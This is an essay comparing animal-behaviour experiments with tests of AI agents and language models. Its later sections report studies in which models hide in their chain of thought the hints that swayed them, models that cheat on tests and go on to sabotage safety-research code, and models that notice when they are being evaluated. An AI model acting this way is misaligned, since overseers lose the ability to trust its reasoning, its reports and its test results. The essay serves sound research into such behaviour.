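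The warblers apparently recognised many large eggs that they could not remove. The evidence is not conclusive, because for large eggs alone the gap between pecking and rejection was not significant (p = 0.145). Across all 404 nests, where recognition was judged by ejection, desertion, burial or peck marks, the birds also seemed to recognise large eggs less often than medium ones (p = 0.007). The films are a better measure than nest checks, which miss any pecking that leaves no mark, but far fewer nests were filmed.

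An agent that misses a coin may be uninterested in it or unable to reach it. Langosco and colleagues counted agents that died or got stuck separately from agents that missed the coin and reached the end of the level. However, they measured dying and getting stuck on the training levels, where the coin is usually at the end. An agent can be good at reaching the end and still be bad at climbing to a ledge off its usual route. Researchers could check this by building levels in which the only way forward is over such a ledge. If the agent climbs the ledge in those levels, it could also have reached a coin there. The invisible-coin baseline guards against the opposite mistake of crediting an agent with wanting coins that it hits by accident.

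### Agent or device

An observer who sees only how something moves can try to tell skilled pursuit of the wrong goal from incompetence by checking whether the pursuit of some goal predicts its path better than a fixed rule does. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) proposes this comparison, building on Dennett's distinction between explaining a system by its mechanism and by its beliefs and goals.

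Langosco's group applied the method to paths through a 20-by-20 grid. The calculation works as follows:

1. List the possible goals. Each accessible square is one, and "wherever the target is now" is another. All start out equally likely.
2. For each goal, work out how probable the observed path is if the walker takes the best step with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and a random step otherwise. Average the result over all values of $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1, since nobody knows how careless the walker is.
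3. Do the same for fixed rules. A rule takes account only of what lies directly ahead (an empty square, a wall, the start or the target) and gives one action for each. It also slips at an unknown rate.
4. Average over all the goals to get $p_{\rm agt}$ and over all the rules to get $p_{\rm dev}$, then compare the two.

Langosco and colleagues give the results as negative logarithms, so a smaller number means a better prediction.

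| Path | $-\log p_{\rm agt}$ | $-\log p_{\rm dev}$ | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the target in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the target has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders after its own starting point has moved | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the target wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

In the second row, the two numbers differ by 15.9. Goals therefore predict the path about $e^{15.9}$, or eight million, times better than fixed rules do. If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, the probability of an agent is

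$$\frac{p_{\rm agt}}{p_{\rm agt} + p_{\rm dev}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-15.9}} > 0.9999.$$

Fixed rules do badly here because a rule based only on the next square must give the same action whenever that square is empty, so each turn in open space counts as a slip. For the wandering path, the rules score better by 3, which gives $1/(1+e^{3}) \approx 0.05$. The published figure is 0.0674, and rounding in the 72 and the 69 could explain the difference.

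A path of 50 random steps, with four directions to choose from each time, has a negative log probability of $50 \times \ln 4 \approx 69$. The fixed rules therefore predicted the path about as well as random guessing, and the goals did slightly worse. So the low figure does not mean that the calculation found the rule behind the wandering. The method only compares the two kinds of explanation, and one will score better even when both are poor.

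The researchers scripted all of these paths rather than taking them from a trained network, and they designed the one in the second row to match what their maze-solving mouse did. The table therefore shows that the calculation sorts clear cases correctly, but the calculation might do less well with a real agent.

Besides the difficulty of the calculation in large environments, Langosco and colleagues point out that sensible prior probabilities for the goals are generally hard to choose, and that groups of agents do not fit naturally into either category. CoinRun would present a further difficulty, because the goal "get as far right as possible" and the very simple rule "press right" predict much the same path. The answer would then depend mostly on the prior probabilities. The method suits the mouse better, because no such simple rule would get it through a new maze to the corner.

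### Strange or meaningful

In the spring of 1937, Tinbergen and Konrad Lorenz, the other founder of ethology, strung a rope between two tall trees in Austria and pulled cardboard dummies along it above young geese, ducks and turkeys. *Dilemmas in the Constitution of and Exportation of Ethological Facts* (Burkhardt, 2008) reports that the dummy's shape made no difference to the geese and ducks, but the turkeys gave more alarm calls when it had a short neck. One dummy, with its wings close to one end, looked like a hawk when it moved one way and like a long-necked goose when it moved the other, and it alarmed the turkeys more when it looked like a hawk. Tinbergen and Lorenz concluded that natural selection had given turkeys an inborn response to the outline of a predator.

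The two outlines probably also differed in how familiar they were, so using the same piece of cardboard for the hawk and the goose may not have controlled the experiment as well as it seems. *The hawk/goose story* (Moura-Neto, Schleidt and Shalter, 2011) treats the effect as selective habituation. Habituation is the gradual loss of a response to something that keeps happening without consequence. Young birds that often see geese and ducks overhead would stop reacting to long necks but would still be alarmed by hawks, which are rare.

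Testing birds that have never seen anything fly over them can help decide between the two explanations. The hawk outline should alarm them more than the goose outline from the start if the response is inborn, but not if it comes from habituation. Wolfgang Schleidt, a student of Lorenz, raised turkeys indoors without windows and reported in 1961 that the results favoured habituation. He also found that turkeys responded to the speed of a dummy and not to particular shapes. The answer may differ between species, since Helmut Mueller and Patricia Parker reported in 1980 that the heart rates of inexperienced ducklings varied more under a hawk model than under a goose model.

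The original explanation remained popular anyway. Burkhardt notes that the dummies appeared on the covers of two textbooks in the 1960s, and that the Smithsonian's museum shop sold hawk stickers to keep songbirds from flying into windows. People still use such stickers, although there is no evidence that they work.

Any altered level is somewhat unfamiliar to a trained agent, and the agent may play badly just because the picture differs from those it trained on. (Some language models can recognise an unusual situation as a test.) A *sham change* controls for this unfamiliarity because it is about as large and strange as the real change but doesn't alter the feature being studied.

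Biologists regularly use sham changes. In *Response time of an avian prey to a simulated hawk attack*, researchers launched stuffed sparrowhawks at pigeons and used a square fabric bag as a control, to check that the pigeons weren't just reacting to a moving object. In *Evaluating Aversion to Eye‐Like Stimuli as a Foraging Deterrent*, researchers offered herring gulls plain boxes or boxes with eyes on them. The gulls pecked at the plain box in 44 of 45 presentations and at the box with eyes in 21 of 45, so the strangeness of a box cannot explain why they avoided the eyes.

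In each of 13 nests, Li and colleagues marked one of the warblers' own eggs with a waterproof pen, and the birds pecked none of the marked eggs. So a researcher's visit and a pen mark are not enough to cause pecking, but warblers might still peck at any clay object. A clay egg that closely imitated their own could have tested this. The spotted model was meant to imitate their eggs, but the warblers rejected it more often than the plain blue one. Li and colleagues suggest that its paint may have matched real eggs poorly in ultraviolet light.

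An agent may collect fewer coins after they are painted blue even if it doesn't find them by their colour. Suppose that it normally collects 90% of coins, but only 50% when they are blue, and 55% when they keep their colour and an equally large patch of the background turns blue instead. Most of the drop then happens without any change to the coins, and their colour might explain only about five percentage points of it. Beylier's group used this kind of control when they altered the score display and the wall in Breakout as well as the bricks.

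Using several sham changes is safer, because one that seems harmless may affect something the agent relies on. In Amidar, changing the score display made the agents play differently, even though the display looks decorative. A researcher who had used that change as the sham would have underestimated the effect of the real change.

Unfamiliarity is a more serious problem for tests that measure a fall in score than for tests that record where the agent goes. An unfamiliar image can easily make an agent slow or clumsy, but it is much less likely to make the agent travel skilfully, across many mazes, to the corner where the cheese used to be.

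### Unequal presentation

Birds can also get used to a dummy during the experiment. Tinbergen's herring gull chicks showed an unexpected preference for a black patch. He later blamed this on his mistake of showing the red-patched model more often than the others. He adjusted the figures to allow for this, and went on to describe an experiment he had never carried out, in which he showed all the models equally often.

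In 2009, *Tinbergen revisited* reported both versions of the experiment, done with replicas of his models. When the researchers showed the red-patched model more often than the others, the chicks did not prefer it. When they showed all the models equally often, the chicks preferred the red-patched one, and the order of the others stayed the same. Showing the red-patched model more often had made the chicks lose interest in it disproportionately. Tinbergen's correction was therefore roughly right, but researchers could confirm this only by running the experiment with equal presentation, not from adjusted figures.

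The gulls that saw boxes with eyes changed in a similar way, avoiding the eyes strongly on the first trial and less strongly on the second. If the researchers had shown one kind of box three times and another only once, they could have mistaken this change for a difference between the boxes.

The coin agent does not have this problem, because its weights are fixed and it has no memory. It responds to a picture the same way the hundredth time as the first. An agent that has memory or continues to learn can change during testing, so a researcher should start every test from the same saved copy, which is impossible with a chick.

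The layout of the levels or the way the researcher counts can still favor one option. When Langosco and colleagues made an agent choose between a yellow gem and a red line, they left out the mazes where the line blocked the way to the gem. They do not mention leaving out mazes where the gem blocked the way to the line, in which an agent heading for the line would touch the gem first. Suppose that each kind of blockage occurs in 10 of 100 mazes and that the agent has no preference. A researcher who left out only the first kind would count the gem as chosen in all 10 mazes where it is in the way and in half of the other 80, which makes 50 of 90, or 56%. This effect is far too small to explain the 89% they found, but it would push the figure in the same direction. The later mazes without dead ends avoided the problem.

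### One network is one animal

Burkhardt recounts a conversation in Cambridge in 1949 in which Lorenz and Tinbergen discussed how often a biologist must see an animal do something before saying that the species does it. Lorenz said that he had never made such a claim without seeing the behaviour at least five times. Tinbergen laughed and told him that he, Lorenz, had often done so after seeing it once, and Lorenz cheerfully admitted it.

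Five sightings of one goose are also weaker evidence about geese than one sighting of each of five geese. In the experiment with the boxes, 15 gulls saw the eyes three times each. Seven never pecked at the box, and the other eight pecked in 21 of their 24 presentations, so the average pecking rate of 47% describes hardly any of the gulls. Simply comparing 44 pecks with 21 also treats all the presentations as separate evidence, although each gull supplied three. A second analysis, of a type that can allow for repeated tests of the same bird, also found that gulls were less likely to peck at the eyes.

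A trained network corresponds to one gull, and an episode to one presentation. Suppose that a researcher trains $m$ networks from different seeds and tests each in $k$ episodes. If $\sigma_b$ is the spread between networks and $\sigma_w$ the typical spread between episodes of the same network, the standard error of the average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{m k}}.$$

Running more episodes per network reduces only the second term. For example, if a choice between two objects has $\sigma_b = 0.3$ and $\sigma_w = 0.4$, testing one network in 10,000 episodes leaves a standard error of 0.30, while testing 20 networks in 20 episodes each reduces it to 0.07 with only 400 episodes in total. Differences between seeds can be as large as this $\sigma_b$, as when agents with the same training split about evenly between a red line and a green one.

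Even when every network in a test does the same thing, a small sample can miss exceptions. If a share $q$ of all seeds would produce an exception, the chance of seeing none in ten networks is $(1-q)^{10}$. This stays above 5% until $q$ reaches about 26%, so ten identical results are compatible with a quarter of all seeds producing exceptions.

Varying the seed shows how far a result holds for one kind of training, but other kinds may differ. In 1955 three American psychologists repeated the hawk and goose experiment with white leghorn chickens, found no effect of shape and called Tinbergen's hypothesis untenable. Tinbergen replied that nobody can disprove a finding about one species by testing another, and that domestic breeds often behave differently from their wild ancestors. His reply was fair, but it also meant that he could not generalise from turkeys to birds in general. Similarly,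 if an agent with a different network or training algorithm followed the moved coin, this would narrow the claim from CoinRun without refuting the original result. With agents, researchers can then change only the network or only the algorithm to find out which matters.

### A short protocol

Suppose that the coin agent really did hop on flat, empty ground, and that someone proposed that training had kept the hopping because it dodges enemies. A careful test could go as follows:

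1. *Name the rivals.* Hopping may dodge enemies, it may be a by-product of learning to jump over pits, or it may get the agent to the coin faster.
2. *Predict before testing.* If hopping is for dodging enemies, agents trained without enemies should not hop. If it is a by-product of jumping over pits, it should disappear in agents trained without pits. If it is for speed, it should disappear when the designers make hopping slower than running. The researcher writes down these predictions, including the results that would count against the favoured explanation.
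3. *Include a sham change.* Levels without enemies also look emptier. Another group of agents should train on levels that have lost a similar amount of harmless scenery.
4. *Measure skill separately.* An agent that has learned very little may not hop because it hardly moves. The retrained agents must still be able to reach the coin, and to clear pits if their levels have any.
5. *Vary the seeds.* The researcher trains perhaps 20 networks on each kind of level and compares networks, not individual hops. With the original levels, the three altered versions and the sham, this makes 100 training runs. At the 30 hours that one run took Langosco's group on a graphics processor, they would need 3,000 hours, so it may be sensible to start with a smaller game.
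6. *Test the surviving explanation with a new intervention.* If hopping disappeared only when there were no enemies, the researcher could train new agents with enemies that fly at the height of a hop. Hopping would now run the agent into enemies, so the new agents should learn to stay on the ground. If they hop as much as before, the explanation is probably wrong even though it passed the earlier tests.

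## Does the method work on language models that give their own reasons?

We can't ask the coin agent why it hops, but a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, will answer such a question in fluent English. Many recent language models are also reasoning models, which learned through reinforcement learning to write out a long *chain of thought* before they answer. The chain of thought looks like a direct record of why the model chose its answer, and many researchers hope people can read it to catch bad reasoning before it does harm.

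Writing down a reason is also a behaviour. Training may have reinforced it because it led to correct answers or because people liked it, and neither requires the reason to be accurate. The model's stated reason is therefore just another plausible explanation of its behaviour. Researchers can test it as they would test an observer's explanation, by changing a cue and checking whether the answer changes.

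### Hints in exam questions

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) introduced the main test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models questions with a hint towards one answer, such as an expert's supposed opinion. The models changed their answers to match the hint but did not mention it in their explanations. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that, in that study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had influenced the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

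Young repeated the experiment on 12 reasoning models whose weights are public, with 498 multiple-choice questions from a general exam and a graduate-level science exam. For each question, the procedure was as follows:

1. The model answers the question without a hint.
2. The researcher picks one of the three wrong answers at random and asks the question again with a hint towards it.
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint counts as having influenced it.
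4. In those cases only, another language model reads the chain of thought and judges whether it acknowledges the hint.

The first three steps are a cue test, and the fourth compares its result with the reason the model gave. Young's main method used the model Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method searched the text for telltale phrases and passed unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

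| Hint | Cases where the model switched | Acknowledged (main judge) | Acknowledged (phrase search and panel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A data tag labelled as the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
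| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

By the main judge's figures, the models acknowledged 69.7% of the hints that had influenced them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained very little of this variation ($R^2 = 0.07$).

Young concludes that models acknowledge social pressure, such as a professor's opinion, less often than hints that involve breaking rules, but this depends on the judging method. With the phrase search, models acknowledged the professor's opinion more often than any other hint, probably because the search counts any mention of the professor, while the main judge also required the reasoning to rest on the professor's opinion. Young says that relative rankings stay the same under both methods, but the rankings of both hints and models change. For example, Qwen3.5-27B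 ranks seventh of the 12 models with the main judge and first with the phrase search.

Both studies tested DeepSeek-R1. Chen's group reported a rate of 39%, while Young's two judging methods gave 74.8% and 94.8%. Young's hints were more explicit, and the company serving the model may have updated it between the studies. Such a rate is weak evidence about the model alone, because it also depends on the hints and the judging method.

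Some of the switches may also have happened by chance. Young's sixth hint only moved the target answer to the top of the list, without adding any text, and models switched to it in 186 of 5,976 runs. This is a rough estimate of how often a model picks a particular wrong answer without being told to. If 186 of the 650 switches in the first row of the table were also accidents, and the main judge found no acknowledgement in them, the acknowledgement rate for the other 464 would be about 50% instead of 35.5%. Langosco's group allowed for a similar problem by measuring how often an agent touches an invisible coin. A sham hint, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor found the question interesting, would provide a similar baseline here.

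Young also searched the chains of thought and the final answers separately for words connected with the hint. These words appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only about 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young calls this suppression, which seems too strong. The prompt told the models to select one answer and did not ask them to justify it, so they may have left out the hint along with the rest of their reasoning. Asking the models for their reasons would show whether they still left out the hint.

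### Is an explanation false if it leaves something out?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) objects that the hint test mistakes an incomplete explanation for a false one. A short text cannot list everything that influenced a large network. For instance, a hint might prompt a model to consider answer C, and the model might then write out an argument that leads it to choose C. The chain of thought would leave out the hint, but would still have helped to determine the answer.

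To test this, they gave hints to three small models. By the usual standard, at least 80% of the resulting explanations were unfaithful. In those cases, they replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots and checked whether the model still gave the same answer, which resembles a consequence test. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one, so the written reasoning had often contributed to the answer.

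Zaman and Srivastava also had the models answer each question 128 times. If $n$ of these attempts end in the hinted answer and $c$ of those mention the hint, the probability that at least one of $k$ randomly chosen explanations mentions it is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

When the hint was the professor's opinion, this probability came close to 0.9 for one model at $k = 16$ but stayed below 0.5 for the other two. Drawing more explanations made little difference when the hint was a data tag or a pattern of black squares.

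They take the increase for the professor hint as a sign that many of the single explanations were incomplete, not false. But the figure at $k = 16$ can be high even when each explanation is very unlikely to mention the hint. If each has a 13% chance of mentioning it, someone who reads only one explanation will miss the hint 87% of the time, yet the chance that at least one of 16 mentions it is $1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.89$.

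The objection shows that written reasoning can still be relevant when it doesn't mention a hint. But an incomplete explanation can mislead someone looking for the cue that controls the model's behavior as much as a false one can, because both leave out that cue.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tests the role of the reasoning more directly by putting the hint inside it. The researchers insert a fragment into the model's chain of thought that tells it to leave something, such as Einstein, out of its answer and gives a reason. Some reasons are mild (pseudo-scientific groups have misused Einstein's name) and others are extreme (hatred of humans). Since the question stays the same, a change in the answer must come from the inserted reasoning. As the title indicates, the reasoning affects what models produce, but they do not report this influence.

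### Price, rating and other cues in a shop

Language models also act as agents that browse websites and buy things, and many cues in a shop could affect their choices. Cherep and colleagues describe their group's experiments, in which a program alters a shopping website's pages before the agent sees them. It might change a price or rating, for example, and leave the rest of the page the same. The researchers also varied the user's profile and added *nudges*, which are small changes in presentation that steer a choice without removing any option. The agents, built on leading models, were far more sensitive than human shoppers to all of these changes.

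Sensitivity to ratings and prices is not necessarily a fault, because an agent that knows nothing about what its user wants has good reason to favor the best rating or a low price. Sensitivity to nudges is harder to defend. Like other cue tests, the experiment does not show what in the model's training made it so responsive.

Such an experiment can also expose a wrong explanation. Suppose an agent buys the first of two lamps in 50% of runs when both have 4.3 stars, and in 85% of runs when the first has 4.6. Each time, it writes that it chose the lamp for its price. The prices were the same throughout, so they cannot explain the increase.

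Cherep and colleagues also give a shopping version of their two negotiators who win the same discount. One agent works out what its user wants, another recommends whatever has high ratings, and both may lead to the same number of purchases. Write $M$ for the usual measure of success and $\phi$ for the property of interest, here the agent's strategy. The measure cannot reveal the strategy if there are two policies with

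$$M(\pi_A) = M(\pi_B) \quad \text{but} \quad \phi(\pi_A) \neq \phi(\pi_B).$$

A behavioural test adds a second measure $B$, which must differ whenever the strategies do:

$$\phi(\pi_A) \neq \phi(\pi_B) \;\Rightarrow\; B(\pi_A) \neq B(\pi_B).$$

Here $B$ could be how much an agent's recommendations change when someone alters the ratings. The definition requires the test to detect every difference in strategy, but it allows other differences to affect the result too. Two agents could score differently on $B$ because one reacts to any change in the page. A researcher would therefore also need to try a sham change, such as a new stock number, before concluding that an agent is following the ratings.

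Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) stress in *AI Agent Behavioral Science* that an agent's behaviour comes from a system, which can include a memory and tools as well as a model. Researchers can therefore change the memory too, which they cannot easily do with a gull.

### Agents on an island with nothing to do

The 13 agents without an objective in *Is this machine playing?* were copies of a coding assistant running Claude Opus 4.7. Each controlled a body on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The researchers used the recordings to draw up an *ethogram*, a catalogue of observed behaviours, and had a language model label what each agent was doing at each time. The agents built towers, climbed hills, laid out patterns, invented sports and experimented with the island's physics. One laid out a new figure on the ground every hour for 25 hours.

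The agents wrote constantly about what they were doing, but they were sometimes wrong. One celebrated a record of 50 juggling cycles, then checked the timing and found that it had caught the cube immediately each time, before the cube had really flown. The researchers had a language model score the runs for signs of play. They told it to count only actions with a visible result in the world and to use the agent's words only to interpret those actions, which is a sensible rule for any subject that describes itself.

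The researchers may have prompted all this activity themselves. A file in each agent's workspace described the agent as naturally curious and easily bored. When the researchers ran five more agents without this file and with a shorter prompt, they saw no clear difference in the range of activities, so the description was apparently not necessary. But two other possible cues remained. The template for the agents' notes suggested recording hypotheses along with what would confirm or refute them, which could well encourage experiments. And whenever an agent stopped, an automatic message asked it to continue doing whatever it wanted. Nobody has yet removed these cues one at a time.

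How much the agents played also depended on the model. Claude Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as Haiku 4.5, another Claude model, on each sign of play. Agents that ran on GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.6 did far fewer kinds of things, and only one of the five GPT-5.5 agents reported building a tower. But those agents also used different coding assistants, so the models may not explain the whole difference.

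The study's best causal evidence concerns the agents' skills. The island's twelve cubes are enough for two towers of five, and to build more, an agent must throw the rock hard enough to produce new cubes. One agent had written this technique in its notes and built six towers on average when asked to build as many as it could. When the researchers erased every mention of the technique, it built two. Its scores on three other tasks did not change, so the erasure had not made it worse at everything. Another agent had wrongly noted that stacking cubes was unreliable, and it built higher towers after the researchers erased this note. In both cases, the written belief helped determine what the agent did, which is more than the hint experiments usually find for a stated reason.

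Play also seems to have been useful. When the researchers asked agents to put objects on the island's highest point, those that had spent 30 hours there placed an average of 10.3, compared with 3.5 for newcomers. This benefit cannot explain why the agents played, because the model's weights did not change on the island and nothing there rewarded play. If play was selected for some reason, that selection must have happened during the model's earlier training, which the researchers did not vary.

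They say they have not explained how the behaviour arose. They argue that the agents cannot merely be replaying memorised examples, because the island was new and what the agents learned there improved their later performance. This is a good argument against memorisation, but the model could still have learned from human writing how a curious character behaves, and then behaved like one in a new place.

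### The same shortcut under different instructions

To find out why a language model has a habit, researchers can change its training, as they did with the maze agents. They can also keep the rewarded behaviour the same and change how the training prompt describes it. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) did this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study from the AI company Anthropic. They trained models on programming tasks that a model could pass by cheating, for example by making the tests report success when the program did not work. Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in other situations, including by sabotaging code meant for safety research. When the training prompt presented cheating as acceptable, the models still learned to cheat but misbehaved much less elsewhere.

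Cheating earned reward under both descriptions, so its selected rationale was the same, but the training generalised differently. One explanation is that a model rewarded for cheating against its instructions learns to be the sort of model that ignores what people want, while a model with permission to cheat does not. Another is that the model with permission also learned to misbehave, but only when its prompt contains the sentence giving permission. Putting that sentence back into the later tests would help to decide between these explanations, because the misbehaviour should return if the second is right.

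### Models that recognise a test

A biologist can learn about warblers from a painted egg only if the warbler treats it as an egg. Language models have read a great deal about experiments on language models, and may notice that they are in one. In early runs of the island study, some agents inferred from the names and arrangement of the surrounding folders that they were the subjects of an experiment, and began to write notes about its purpose. The researchers then closed off the rest of the computer so that the agents could no longer see these folders.

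In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed models a mixture of tests and records of real use and asked which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.92. Newer models may well do better.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may still behave the same way in tests as in ordinary use. A researcher can check by giving it the same task with and without a sign that the task is a test, such as a mention of a grader. If the model's behaviour changes, the sign is one of the cues controlling it, and the researcher can't assume that the test results hold in ordinary use.

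The hint experiments may have this problem. A sentence about a stolen answer key is out of place in an exam question, and a model might mention it because it looks like a test of honesty. Models often acknowledged that hint. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers (2025) in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Both results would also fit Young's suggestion that training encourages models to point out ethical violations. Researchers could put the same hint into settings that look less and less like an exam, such as an ordinary request for homework help. If models acknowledged it less often as the setting became more ordinary, the published rates would overstate how often models acknowledge hints in everyday use.
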